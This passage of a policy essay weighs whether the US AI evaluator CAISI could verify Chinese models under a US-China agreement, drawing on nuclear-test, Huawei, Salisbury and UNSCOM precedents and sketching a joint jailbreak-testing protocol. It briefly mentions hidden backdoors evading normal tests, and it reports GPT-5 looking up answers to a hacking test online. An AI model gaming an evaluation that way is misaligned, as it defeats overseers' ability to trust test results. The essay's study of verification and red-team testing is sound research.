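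DHS also wrote that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware", but NIST's release on the CAISI evaluation offers no support for this claim. The order extends to other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, even though such products need not send data to China. Hartford's complaint about blurring the ways of using a model therefore applies more to this order than to CAISI's report. The order may have had little immediate effect on DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) noted that it covered 102 agencies, but that no public disclosure showed any of them using DeepSeek in their working systems.

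The clearest use of a CAISI finding came on November 20, 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The chairmen used CAISI's finding on GLM-5.3's hacking ability to warn that Chinese models could become as hard to remove as Huawei's equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace.

The committees used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, as case studies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law.

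The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to support an American open-weight alternative. Their announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), describes the investigation as partly about whether companies have an affordable American choice. If Congress follows these recommendations, it will be asking for more tests of Chinese products while paying to develop their competitors.

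These uses leave a Chinese developer with no result that would help it. In 2025, LaHood argued for a ban by citing a report that found DeepSeek's models weak and insecure. In 2026, the committees argued for restrictions by citing a finding that Z.ai's model was unusually capable. They also wrote that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", so even a clean result might not reassure them. That concern is technically reasonable, since a well-hidden backdoor could escape a normal test. But a developer has little reason to cooperate with the tester if the results can hurt it but not help it.

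The best reply is that evaluators do not control what politicians do with their work, and that a finding of real danger ought to affect policy. A treaty verifier's findings would also have consequences, possibly severe ones, but the two governments would have agreed on them beforehand and applied them to both sides. The reply mostly clears CAISI's staff of blame, but it does little to change China's incentives, because a Chinese company loses the same contract whether or not CAISI intended that.

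### Beijing's response

China's government has objected for some time to the way Washington treats Chinese technology. MLex's *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked in February 2025 about the attention on DeepSeek. Guo said China opposed ideological divisions, the overstretching of national security and the politicization of technology, and was willing to cooperate with all parties on AI. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, used very similar language about the DHS order in October 2026, accusing Washington of "politicizing technology and trade issues" and promising to protect Chinese companies' rights, according to Bot Mutiny.

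Neither spokesperson was responding to CAISI. Guo spoke more than seven months before CAISI's first report on a Chinese model, and Mao was responding to a ban. Two web searches found no direct reply to a CAISI report from a Chinese official or state media outlet, but that is too little searching to rule one out.

Supporters of disqualification can give good reasons why China might reject CAISI as a verifier, but they can't yet point to a statement in which China does so because of the published assessments. The Foreign Ministry's position also sounded much the same before and after CAISI began publishing. Beijing might have rejected any American government evaluator, including one that published no assessments. A spokesperson's stock phrases are weak evidence of this, though, since the ministry could repeat them in public while its negotiators raised much more specific complaints in private.

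In September 2026, a Chinese magazine translated a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. CNAS had proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, covering jailbreaks and agent hijacking. In a preface, reproduced in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the magazine's editors wrote that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. They were criticizing a research institute and did not mention CAISI's own reports. But if Commerce adopted the proposal, the work would probably go to CAISI, which took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish its assessment. A 72-hour deadline would leave less time to check the results and give Chinese developers more to dispute.

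## The case that publishing them is legitimate and builds credibility

Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at CNAS who used to lead AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology, proposed the 72-hour deadline. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) argues that CAISI publishes too few reports on Chinese models and publishes them too late. He took the argument further that August in an article for Just Security.

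Remler argues that many people and companies now rely on Chinese models, and the developers say little about the models' weaknesses, so somebody else has to test for them and publish the results. He adds that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Other supporters stress that an evaluator earns trust by showing its methods and results.

This reasoning can support the claim that publication serves the public in the evaluator's own country, or the separate claim that it makes the evaluator acceptable to the government whose models it tests. The first can be true without the second, just as a consumer magazine can be very useful to car buyers even if no carmaker would agree to let it decide a lawsuit. Most of the arguments for publishing support only the first claim.

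### Remler's plan

Remler wants the Commerce Department to test quickly and publish what it finds. He says this speed is possible because he saw it while he was at the State Department, when the office that became CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside Commerce for months because its leaders could not reach a decision.

Under his plan, Commerce would announce in advance which models it will test, including major releases from seven Chinese developers. The standard tests would cover censorship, and other agencies would get any classified results within 96 hours. In August he estimated that a properly funded CAISI would cost $60 million a year, six times its 2026 budget. Announcing the list in advance would make the testing more impartial by stopping officials from quietly dropping a model after seeing its scores, but the list includes no American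 developers.

Allies would join the testing, and NIST would turn the results into standards. NIST can't make its guidelines binding, but Remler expects buyers to require compliance over time. He cites SP 800-171, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, which became a condition of defense contracts.

As a last step, a Commerce Department program on foreign technology could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. Remler offers two precedents. In 2024 the department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it wrote a rule for a whole category of products, Chinese connected vehicles. Test results would supply the technical limits for a category-wide rule, but a ban like Kaspersky's would not need them, and a good score would not prevent one.

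Remler writes that any model that passed the standards would count as safe, whether American or foreign. But one of the things he wants to measure is "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and that test would miss an American slant, as CAISI's own questions did. He also wants the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers while it tests their products. He is open about this, and there may be good reasons for it, but no government would choose an office following that plan to evaluate its country's models.

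### What users gain

Users' need for these assessments is a strong argument for publishing them. Two popular programming tools, Cursor and Windsurf, built features on models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), and according to Remler some customers found out only when Chinese characters appeared in their code. The big cloud companies have not met this need. Microsoft is the only one that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, R1, and it now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

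Models can also have weaknesses that few customers would think to look for. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject the Communist Party considers sensitive.

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of the 31 had a result by the day of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

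The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. A count of releases can give a small variant the same weight as a flagship, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone has 32 models. The article gives no matching count for American companies, so it can't show how much the two countries differ. Some developers may also have tested their models without publishing the results. Chinese rules require a security assessment before a public launch, and CAICT tests some models too, though ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. Unpublished or anonymous results are of little use to someone choosing a model.

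An outside evaluator can publish results that a developer has not reported. Z.ai reported coding results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found none from the company on hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards, and published its own on all three.

Publication may also make the models safer. *Red Lines* reports that Tencent's models refused 98% of the harmful biology questions in one benchmark before the company moved to reasoning models, and 6% afterward. ByteDance's refusal rate fell from 96% to 7%. Refusals recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the drop. Remler takes this as a sign that Chinese developers patch their models to match published scores. He may be right, but a patched model is still better than one that refuses only 6% of such questions. The timing doesn't prove that publication caused the recovery, but if it did, a government that kept the same results private would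 not have had that effect.

The argument from users' needs applies to Chinese users too. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that Chinese authorities have told people to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that allow American surveillance. The State Department has instructed US embassies to publicize the dangers of Chinese models. Anyone who defends CAISI's reports as a service to users has to accept that China may publish tests of American models for the same reason. A Chinese diplomat who hears an American embassy warn a third country against DeepSeek is unlikely to see CAISI's tests as consumer advice.

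### Support in Congress

Members of both parties want CAISI to keep publishing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials in June 2026 after reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible".

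In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, objected that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He called the missing results a "critical gap for the U.S. government" and asked for an answer by September 1 on whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for either. But the government could still run those tests in private, so the people who lose most when the results aren't published are outside it.

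Budd cares mainly about security flaws and Khanna about propaganda, so together they are asking for most of what the first DeepSeek report contained. Both are thinking of American readers, and neither suggests in his letter that publication would make China trust CAISI. Budd describes the work as part of a "fight to maintain American leadership in AI". That is an ordinary reason for a senator to support a government office, but Beijing could quote it if the office later accused a Chinese company of breaking an agreement.

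### Is party alignment deepening?

Published scores let readers check advocates' claims about them, and one of Remler's needs checking. He writes that CAISI has found alignment with the party "deepening with every new Chinese model", in Mandarin, English and other languages. These are the scores behind that claim, plus those for DeepSeek V3.1, which *Red Lines* omits when describing the trend.

| Model | Released | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
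|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | about 26% | 7% |

*CCP alignment scores. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.*

The jump from R1 to R1-0528 is large, and China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found the same tendency with a different method. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model gave complete answers 52% of the time in Chinese, and the original R1 only 30%. R1-0528 relied more on template answers, which avoided the question and often read like statements from party representatives.

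The trend then breaks with V3.1, which came out three months after R1-0528 and scored less than half as high in Chinese and about a third as high in English. Ticong attributes the V3.1 figures to one dataset, so the comparison may not be exact, but only a very large difference in the questions would turn that fall into a rise.

Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't restore the trend. NIST reports that it merely matched the older R1-0528 in Chinese when both answered the same questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B scored about 14% in Chinese.

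CAISI's results show a steep rise at one company in early 2025, but they contradict Remler's claim about every new model. CAISI has published no such scores since, so when Remler made the claim in August, he had no CAISI results on any Chinese model from 2026. Khanna's complaint about the missing results is better founded than Remler's account of the trend.

### What an ally's signature adds

Remler argues that regular joint assessments with allies would make restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism". He offers the British and American test of Kimi K3 as a template.

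A second team can make a finding more accurate by noticing a wrong setting or a fault in the scoring. How much it helps depends on whether it repeats the work. UK AISI and CAISI published a single set of results on Kimi K3 under both names, so readers can't see what either would have found alone. Two separate evaluations, compared afterwards, would be a better check.

Impartiality is harder to add, because an ally's signature helps only if the ally would have refused to sign a slanted report. In the earlier example, a report from CAISI alone raised a Chinese ministry's estimate of a violation only from 20% to 28%. If the ministry thinks that Britain signs whatever CAISI writes, adding Britain's signature leaves the estimate at 28%. If it thinks that Britain would block half of the false reports and none of the true ones, the chance of a false alarm falls from 60% to 30%. A report then multiplies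 the odds of a violation by 95/30, or about 3.2, and the estimate rises to 44%. To match the neutral evaluator's 83%, Britain would have to block 11 out of every 12 false reports.

UK AISI is much harder to accuse of singling out China because it spent its first years publicly testing American models. Remler treats this as a fault, complaining that its publications covered only American models until 2026.

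His choice of other partners would weaken the effect. *Red Lines* faults the International Network partly because some of its members "hedge between the United States and China". It proposes a smaller group of allies with "strategic alignment", starting with nine governments, including Taiwan's. The group would test Chinese models together and have a standing process for joint action against Chinese developers.

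This group is poorly suited to persuading Beijing. A signature from a country that hedges would be more persuasive, because that country might well have refused to sign. Taiwan's signature would probably do harm, since Beijing does not accept that Taiwan has a government entitled to sign anything. The group makes more sense for persuading other countries, and Remler also argues that evidence would make restrictions more credible to foreign partners and more likely to survive a legal challenge.

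### Findings that favor Chinese models

CAISI's record is the best argument that publishing can earn a rival's trust. CAISI reported DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower cost, GLM-5.2's lead among open-weight models and GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks. An office that existed to discredit Chinese models would have had reason to leave these findings out.

Such a finding is stronger evidence that an office is honest if a slanted office would be less likely to publish it. If an honest office always publishes a certain kind of result and a slanted one publishes it a quarter of the time, each such result multiplies the odds that the office is honest by four. If a slanted office would also always publish it, the odds don't change.

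An impartial evaluator and one biased against China would both publish most good capability scores for Chinese models. FDD welcomed the evidence of DeepSeek's progress as a reason for broader export controls. Remler wants policy to rest on what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better at it. To someone who thinks this way, a high score for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a reason to act against the company.

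The findings on cost and safeguards are better evidence that CAISI's staff report what they find. CAISI published V4 Pro's lower cost even though this could send customers to DeepSeek. It also reported that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious hacking requests, which was awkward for people who want restrictions. A month later, Remler, one of CAISI's keenest supporters, still wrote that Chinese safeguards were "consistently weak" and that no Chinese model would come close to passing his standards. GLM-5.2 might well fail them because of its other weaknesses, but its refusals make "consistently" wrong.

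CAISI also published details of its testing that Z.ai can dispute. It explained that it ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its own users, and it warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially on security. Z.ai could not dispute these choices if CAISI had kept its assessment secret, so some publication is probably necessary for acceptance, though far from sufficient.

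The record contains only what the Commerce Department released, and the early tests of R1 show that results can go unpublished for months. Remler blames indecision for that delay, but a Chinese official cannot check this and may suspect that the unpublished results were too favorable to DeepSeek.

The other limit is that none of these findings harmed the United States much. CAISI would find it far harder to clear China of a violation after Washington had publicly alleged one, or to report that an American company had broken the agreement. It has never faced either situation. The closest it has come is reporting that GPT-5 looked up some answers to a hacking test online, which was at most a small embarrassment for OpenAI.

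## The case that rivals can verify together without a neutral evaluator

The United States and China might not need an evaluator they both trust if each ran its own tests. A Chinese ministry would not have to decide whether CAISI was honest, because a Chinese institute would have run the same test on the same model. People who hold this view can accept that CAISI is not neutral because they don't think it has to be, just as the buyer and seller of a warehouse don't have to be neutral to count the stock together.

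The procedure makes the count fair. The two sides agree on the test before either knows the result, and both then measure the same thing. Where possible, the people doing the measuring don't know whose sample they have. Each side also gives the other as much access to its systems as it gets in return.

The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries make unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory, follows much the same rules. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply the aircraft itself. The United States and Russia have both left the treaty, so good rules are evidently not enough to keep rivals in an agreement.

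In the earlier example, a suspicious Chinese ministry put the probability of a violation at 28% after a report from CAISI alone. If the ministry's own institute finds the violation, and the ministry considers the institute as reliable as the neutral evaluator in that example, its estimate rises to 83%. Beijing could still lie about what its institute found. But CAISI would have its own result from the same test, so other countries could see the discrepancy and investigate it.

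### Proposals for and against

Some researchers want to build this kind of checking into the chips that run AI models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states add devices to many of their data-center chips to prove that they are following agreed rules. With no referee to enforce the rules, each state complies because it expects the others to stop if it doesn't. The devices do not exist at that scale, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready.

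Verifying open-weight models requires no special chips or inspectors. In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out that researchers anywhere can check such a model against a standard. They propose starting with a working group of American and Chinese experts, who could later write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. They also warn that both governments will be tempted to use safety standards against each other. Chinese writers have made similar suggestions. An article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily called for joint exercises in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and cited Cold War cooperation between scientists as a precedent.

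Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals are best placed to cooperate on research into verification methods and on shared protocols. They are warier of evaluations for biological, chemical or nuclear capabilities, because these involve national security information that could leak to the other side. By that reasoning, the two countries could design a joint test more safely than they could run some of the most important tests together.

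Others think joint verification is the wrong goal for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons and tells the other something about how. Neither side has to trust the other's promises. American officials would learn whether their Chinese counterparts had seriously thought about a risk, which is useful but would not verify that China had kept to a limit.

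In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say that US-China talks on AI should not aim for a treaty or even shared norms. They expect more from regular contact between technical experts, and would leave red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have built some trust. Waiting is a problem, though, because joint measurement may be one of the few ways to build that trust.

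An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that a neutral technical body set the standards and that authorized auditors test all models against them, including Chinese ones. But the United States would enforce this by requiring websites that host foreign open models to make sure the models had passed American safety certifications, an arrangement Beijing would not consider very neutral.

### US and Chinese talks in 2026

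The two governments' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent mostly diplomats and policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions on their industry. Later that year the United States hosted a meeting of the network of AI safety institutes and did not invite China.

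Talks restarted after President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, China's commerce ministry reported that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two sides agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one is about "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one about AI.

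Joint testing has come up only in a weak form. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would help each country improve its own tests but would not let it check the other's results.

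Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent described as a major achievement of the trip in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article mentions no agreement on testing or verification. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

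It is also unclear who would do the testing on the American side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some part in the work, including CAISI, and finds that none has clear responsibility for either model evaluation or risk talks with China. In both countries, it argues, the people who know how to test models are often not the ones with authority.

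Meanwhile, both governments keep publishing accusations. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies by name of copying capabilities from American models, and specified which models each had targeted. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the accusations as smears without addressing the specific claims, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. China's warning about a back door in Claude led Alibaba to ban staff from using it. Tsinghua CISS, the university's security research center in Beijing, worries that such exchanges could undermine the dialogue. In neither case had the accused country examined the evidence together with its accuser.

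### Soviet nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over the size of underground nuclear explosions. Their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Moscow denied it, as did a number of American seismologists, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University.

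The seismologists objected to the way Washington converted shaking into kilotons. An explosion's magnitude *m* depends on its yield *Y* roughly as

m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

where *a* and *b* depend on the rock. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Later published estimates were about 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y for Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y for the Soviet site. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore register about 6.08. Someone who used the Nevada formula would read that as 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

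American officials knew about the difference and corrected for it, but their critics thought the correction was too small. With these formulas, the right correction is about 0.4 units of magnitude. Correcting by only half that much would still make a legal test look like one of about 260 kilotons. An honest analyst could therefore have reported a serious violation because one number was poorly known. The Soviet Union could easily have supplied that number, but no one in Washington was ready to believe it.

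In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured the yields of nuclear explosions together. American scientists went to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, Soviet scientists went to the American site in Nevada, and each team measured an explosion there. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the team calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. Both sides also recorded the explosions on seismometers, so they could compare the seismic magnitude with the yield measured up close.

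The experiment could not prove that any earlier Soviet test had been legal, but it gave both governments a better way to interpret the records they already had. In 1990 they signed new verification rules based on the same methods, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

The independent seismologists had by then been about right for years, using data from outside the Soviet Union, but this had not settled the argument. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. It is hard to tell how much credit it deserves, because relations were improving anyway under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the two countries had already agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. Joint measurement probably works best when both governments want to end the argument.

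### Huawei's equipment in Britain

Britain tried a different arrangement with Huawei. From 2010 a center in Banbury examined the source code of Huawei equipment in British networks. Huawei paid for the center and employed its staff, who had British security clearances. A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government then set up an oversight board under a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The board published a report every year from 2015.

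The reports became very critical. In 2019 the board described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering and said the center could not reliably confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. But the British cyber agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That judgment was unwelcome to people who wanted a ban, and it made the criticism harder to dismiss as politics.

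Huawei publicly accepted the findings and promised to spend $2 billion on improving its software. It had given the examiners access and could see how they reached their conclusions, and it also wanted to keep its British customers.

None of this decided whether Huawei stayed in Britain's 5G networks. In January 2020 Britain allowed the company a limited role in them. In May the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer buy many of the chips it had been using. British officials concluded that they would not be able to vouch for equipment built with replacement chips, and in July the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and ordered what was already installed to be removed by the end of 2027. Huawei said the decision was about American trade policy.

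Of these cases, the Banbury center is the best evidence that a company will accept harsh findings from a rival country's examiners if those examiners have real access and publish favorable findings as well as unfavorable ones. But a Chinese AI developer may mainly notice that Huawei opened its code for ten years and still lost the market.

### The Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's defense laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, and the British government blamed Russia. The laboratory's chief executive said publicly that his scientists had identified the substance but not where it was made. The government had relied on intelligence to link it to Russia.

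Britain then asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, to check the identification. An OPCW team took its own samples and sent them to laboratories that the organization had approved through regular proficiency tests. The laboratories identified the same chemical as Porton Down had. The OPCW did not say who had used it, and Britain had not asked it to.

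Russia rejected the British case before and after this confirmation. It had asked for a joint investigation, which Britain refused, arguing that a suspect should not help to investigate itself. The OPCW's executive council voted the Russian proposal down by 15 to 6, with 17 countries abstaining. After the results came out, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had prepared to check the laboratories' work, so a precaution that made the result more accurate also gave Russia a way to attack it.

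The chemistry was verified about as well as it could be, but this did not change the Russian government's public position. The effect on other governments is harder to judge. More than 20 countries had already expelled Russian diplomats in support of Britain more than two weeks before the OPCW reported, but many of those that abstained had not taken sides.

Supporters of joint verification can say that nobody tried their method here, since Russia never got to measure anything. I would be surprised if it had helped, because chemical analysis would have told a government that had ordered the attack nothing new, but there is no way to test this.

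### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts. Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the first year, but they still supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. In 1995 they got Iraq to admit to a biological weapons program it had denied for four years.

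Iraq had long called the UNSCOM inspectors spies, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true. The United States had used UNSCOM's equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications, and according to The Washington Post, it had done some of this without the commission's knowledge.

The inspectors had already left Iraq by then, so the reports did not cause the breakdown, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return because Russia, China and France could now cite the spying when they argued for a different body. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission staffed by UN employees instead of experts on loan from their governments.

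Spying gave Iraq a good reason to refuse UNSCOM access, though it did not make UNSCOM's findings about weapons false. CAISI would start with the same handicap because the Action Plan gives it intelligence tasks. Officials in Beijing can also read Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, in which former American officials recommend talks with China partly so that Washington can learn about Beijing's vulnerabilities.

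### A joint test of an open-weight model

Open-weight models avoid much of this trouble because neither side has to visit the other. Suppose countries A and B have signed the agreement from the earlier example, which allows a jailbroken model to comply with at most 10% of hacking requests. A developer in B is about to release an open-weight model. The two national institutes could test it as follows.

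1. They agree in writing on the jailbreaks, the number of attempts, the software settings and the guide for scoring answers.
2. Before the release, each institute writes 300 requests and sends the other a *hash* of the file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It does not reveal the contents, but any later change to the file would produce a different one.
3. When the developer publishes the weights, both institutes compute a hash of them to confirm that they have the same model. They then exchange their requests and check these against the hashes from step 2.
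4. Each institute runs all 600 requests on its own computers. It also runs them on two older models, one from each country.
5. Each institute removes the models' names and mixes up the answers before its scorers see them.
6. The institutes exchange hashes of their results. Once both hashes have arrived, they exchange the results and all the answers.

Sealing the requests before the release keeps the developer from training on them and A's institute from targeting weaknesses it has already found. B's institute could still leak its own 300 requests to the developer. But if the new model then complied with 4% of B's requests and 22% of A's, while the older models complied with about the same share of each half, A would have good reason to suspect a leak.

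The exchange of hashes in step 6 stops either institute from adjusting its result after seeing the other's. The scorers may recognize a model from its style, so they are only partly blind. The institutes should tell each other beforehand that the older models are controls, so that neither government can later present a control result as a real finding, as Russia did with the BZ sample.

Suppose A's institute reports 108 harmful answers out of 600, or 18%, and B's reports 54, or 9%. Only A's result exceeds the limit. A's list includes all 54 of B's answers, and the institutes review the other 54 together. In 14 cases, the model gave A's institute a harmful answer but refused B's, and both institutes get the harmful answer when they rerun those requests. In the other 40, the model gave both institutes nearly the same answer, but the scorers disagreed about whether it would help a hacker. B's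 institute accepts A's scoring on 20 of these.

The two sides now agree that 54 + 14 + 20 = 88 of the 600 answers are harmful, which is 14.7%. With 600 requests, chance alone could move a result near 10% by about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the agreement might have set the violation threshold at 13%. The model exceeds that threshold even if B wins the dispute over all 20 remaining answers.

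B's government could still order its institute to stick to 9%, and the agreement can't prevent that. But a laboratory in a third country could download the same weights, run the same 600 requests and read the disputed answers. Russia's denial over Salisbury did it less harm because very few people could check the samples.

The two countries should start by testing a model from each country that nobody has accused of anything, just as the Joint Verification Experiment measured two explosions that were not in dispute. The work is feasible, since CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory already both use one hacking test, Cybench. The main drawback is that each set of requests can be used for only one round, because after the exchange either side could pass it to its own developers.

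### Closed models

This procedure requires both institutes to have the weights, but the leading American models are closed. If A's institute can test B's open model while B's institute can't test A's closed one, the arrangement lacks the equal access that made the 1988 experiment acceptable. Politics makes equal access hard to arrange. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander consider the subject too "politically radioactive" even to put on the agenda.

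A partial answer is the *secure enclave*, a part of a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The developer sends in the model, the evaluator sends in the questions, and only the result comes out. UK AISI and Anthropic tried this in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the testers used a public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions as stand-ins for secret ones, and that the evaluation took under two hours.

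In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first such test with real secrets on both sides. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against private safety questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Before sending anything, each side requests a signed report from the enclave, listing hashes of the software running on it. Most of that software is public, so either side can rebuild it from the source code and check that the hashes match. This deals with the problem the Banbury center had with Huawei's code.

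The guarantee holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it. In this pilot Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators were relying on the chip makers. The evaluators also had to trust the chips' lowest layer of software without inspecting it, because it is secret. A British or Singaporean institute may be comfortable with that, but a Chinese institute would have to believe that none of the chip makers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American, would help the American government cheat. American officials would hardly trust an enclave on a Huawei chip either.

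Because the questions in an enclave are secret, the developer also can't check whether they were fair, which the joint test of an open model made possible. Hartford made the same complaint about CAISI's private benchmarks. The two institutes could write the questions together and hide them only from the developer, but B would then have to trust that A's institute had not passed them to A's developer.

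An enclave also doesn't prove which model the developer put in it. The method in *Attestable Audits* (2025) ties the published result to a hash of the model, and can later give users evidence that an answer came from that same model. This works for models that a company offers to the public, but it wouldn't help a state worried about a secret military model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that checks on public products in general would miss a large system built for cyberattacks or disinformation.

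### Secret cyber tests

The two institutes could share a hacking test built from old, published flaws. But the most worrying capability is finding new flaws, and a government that tests for it may use ones it hasn't told anyone about. If A showed B a test built from those flaws, it would reveal both the flaws and its own methods.

American testing is becoming more secretive. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that TRAINS, a group that CAISI oversees and that includes the National Security Agency and the Defense Department, will evaluate new models and has not disclosed its benchmarks. Chinese officials could easily cite UNSCOM as a reason to object to such a partner.

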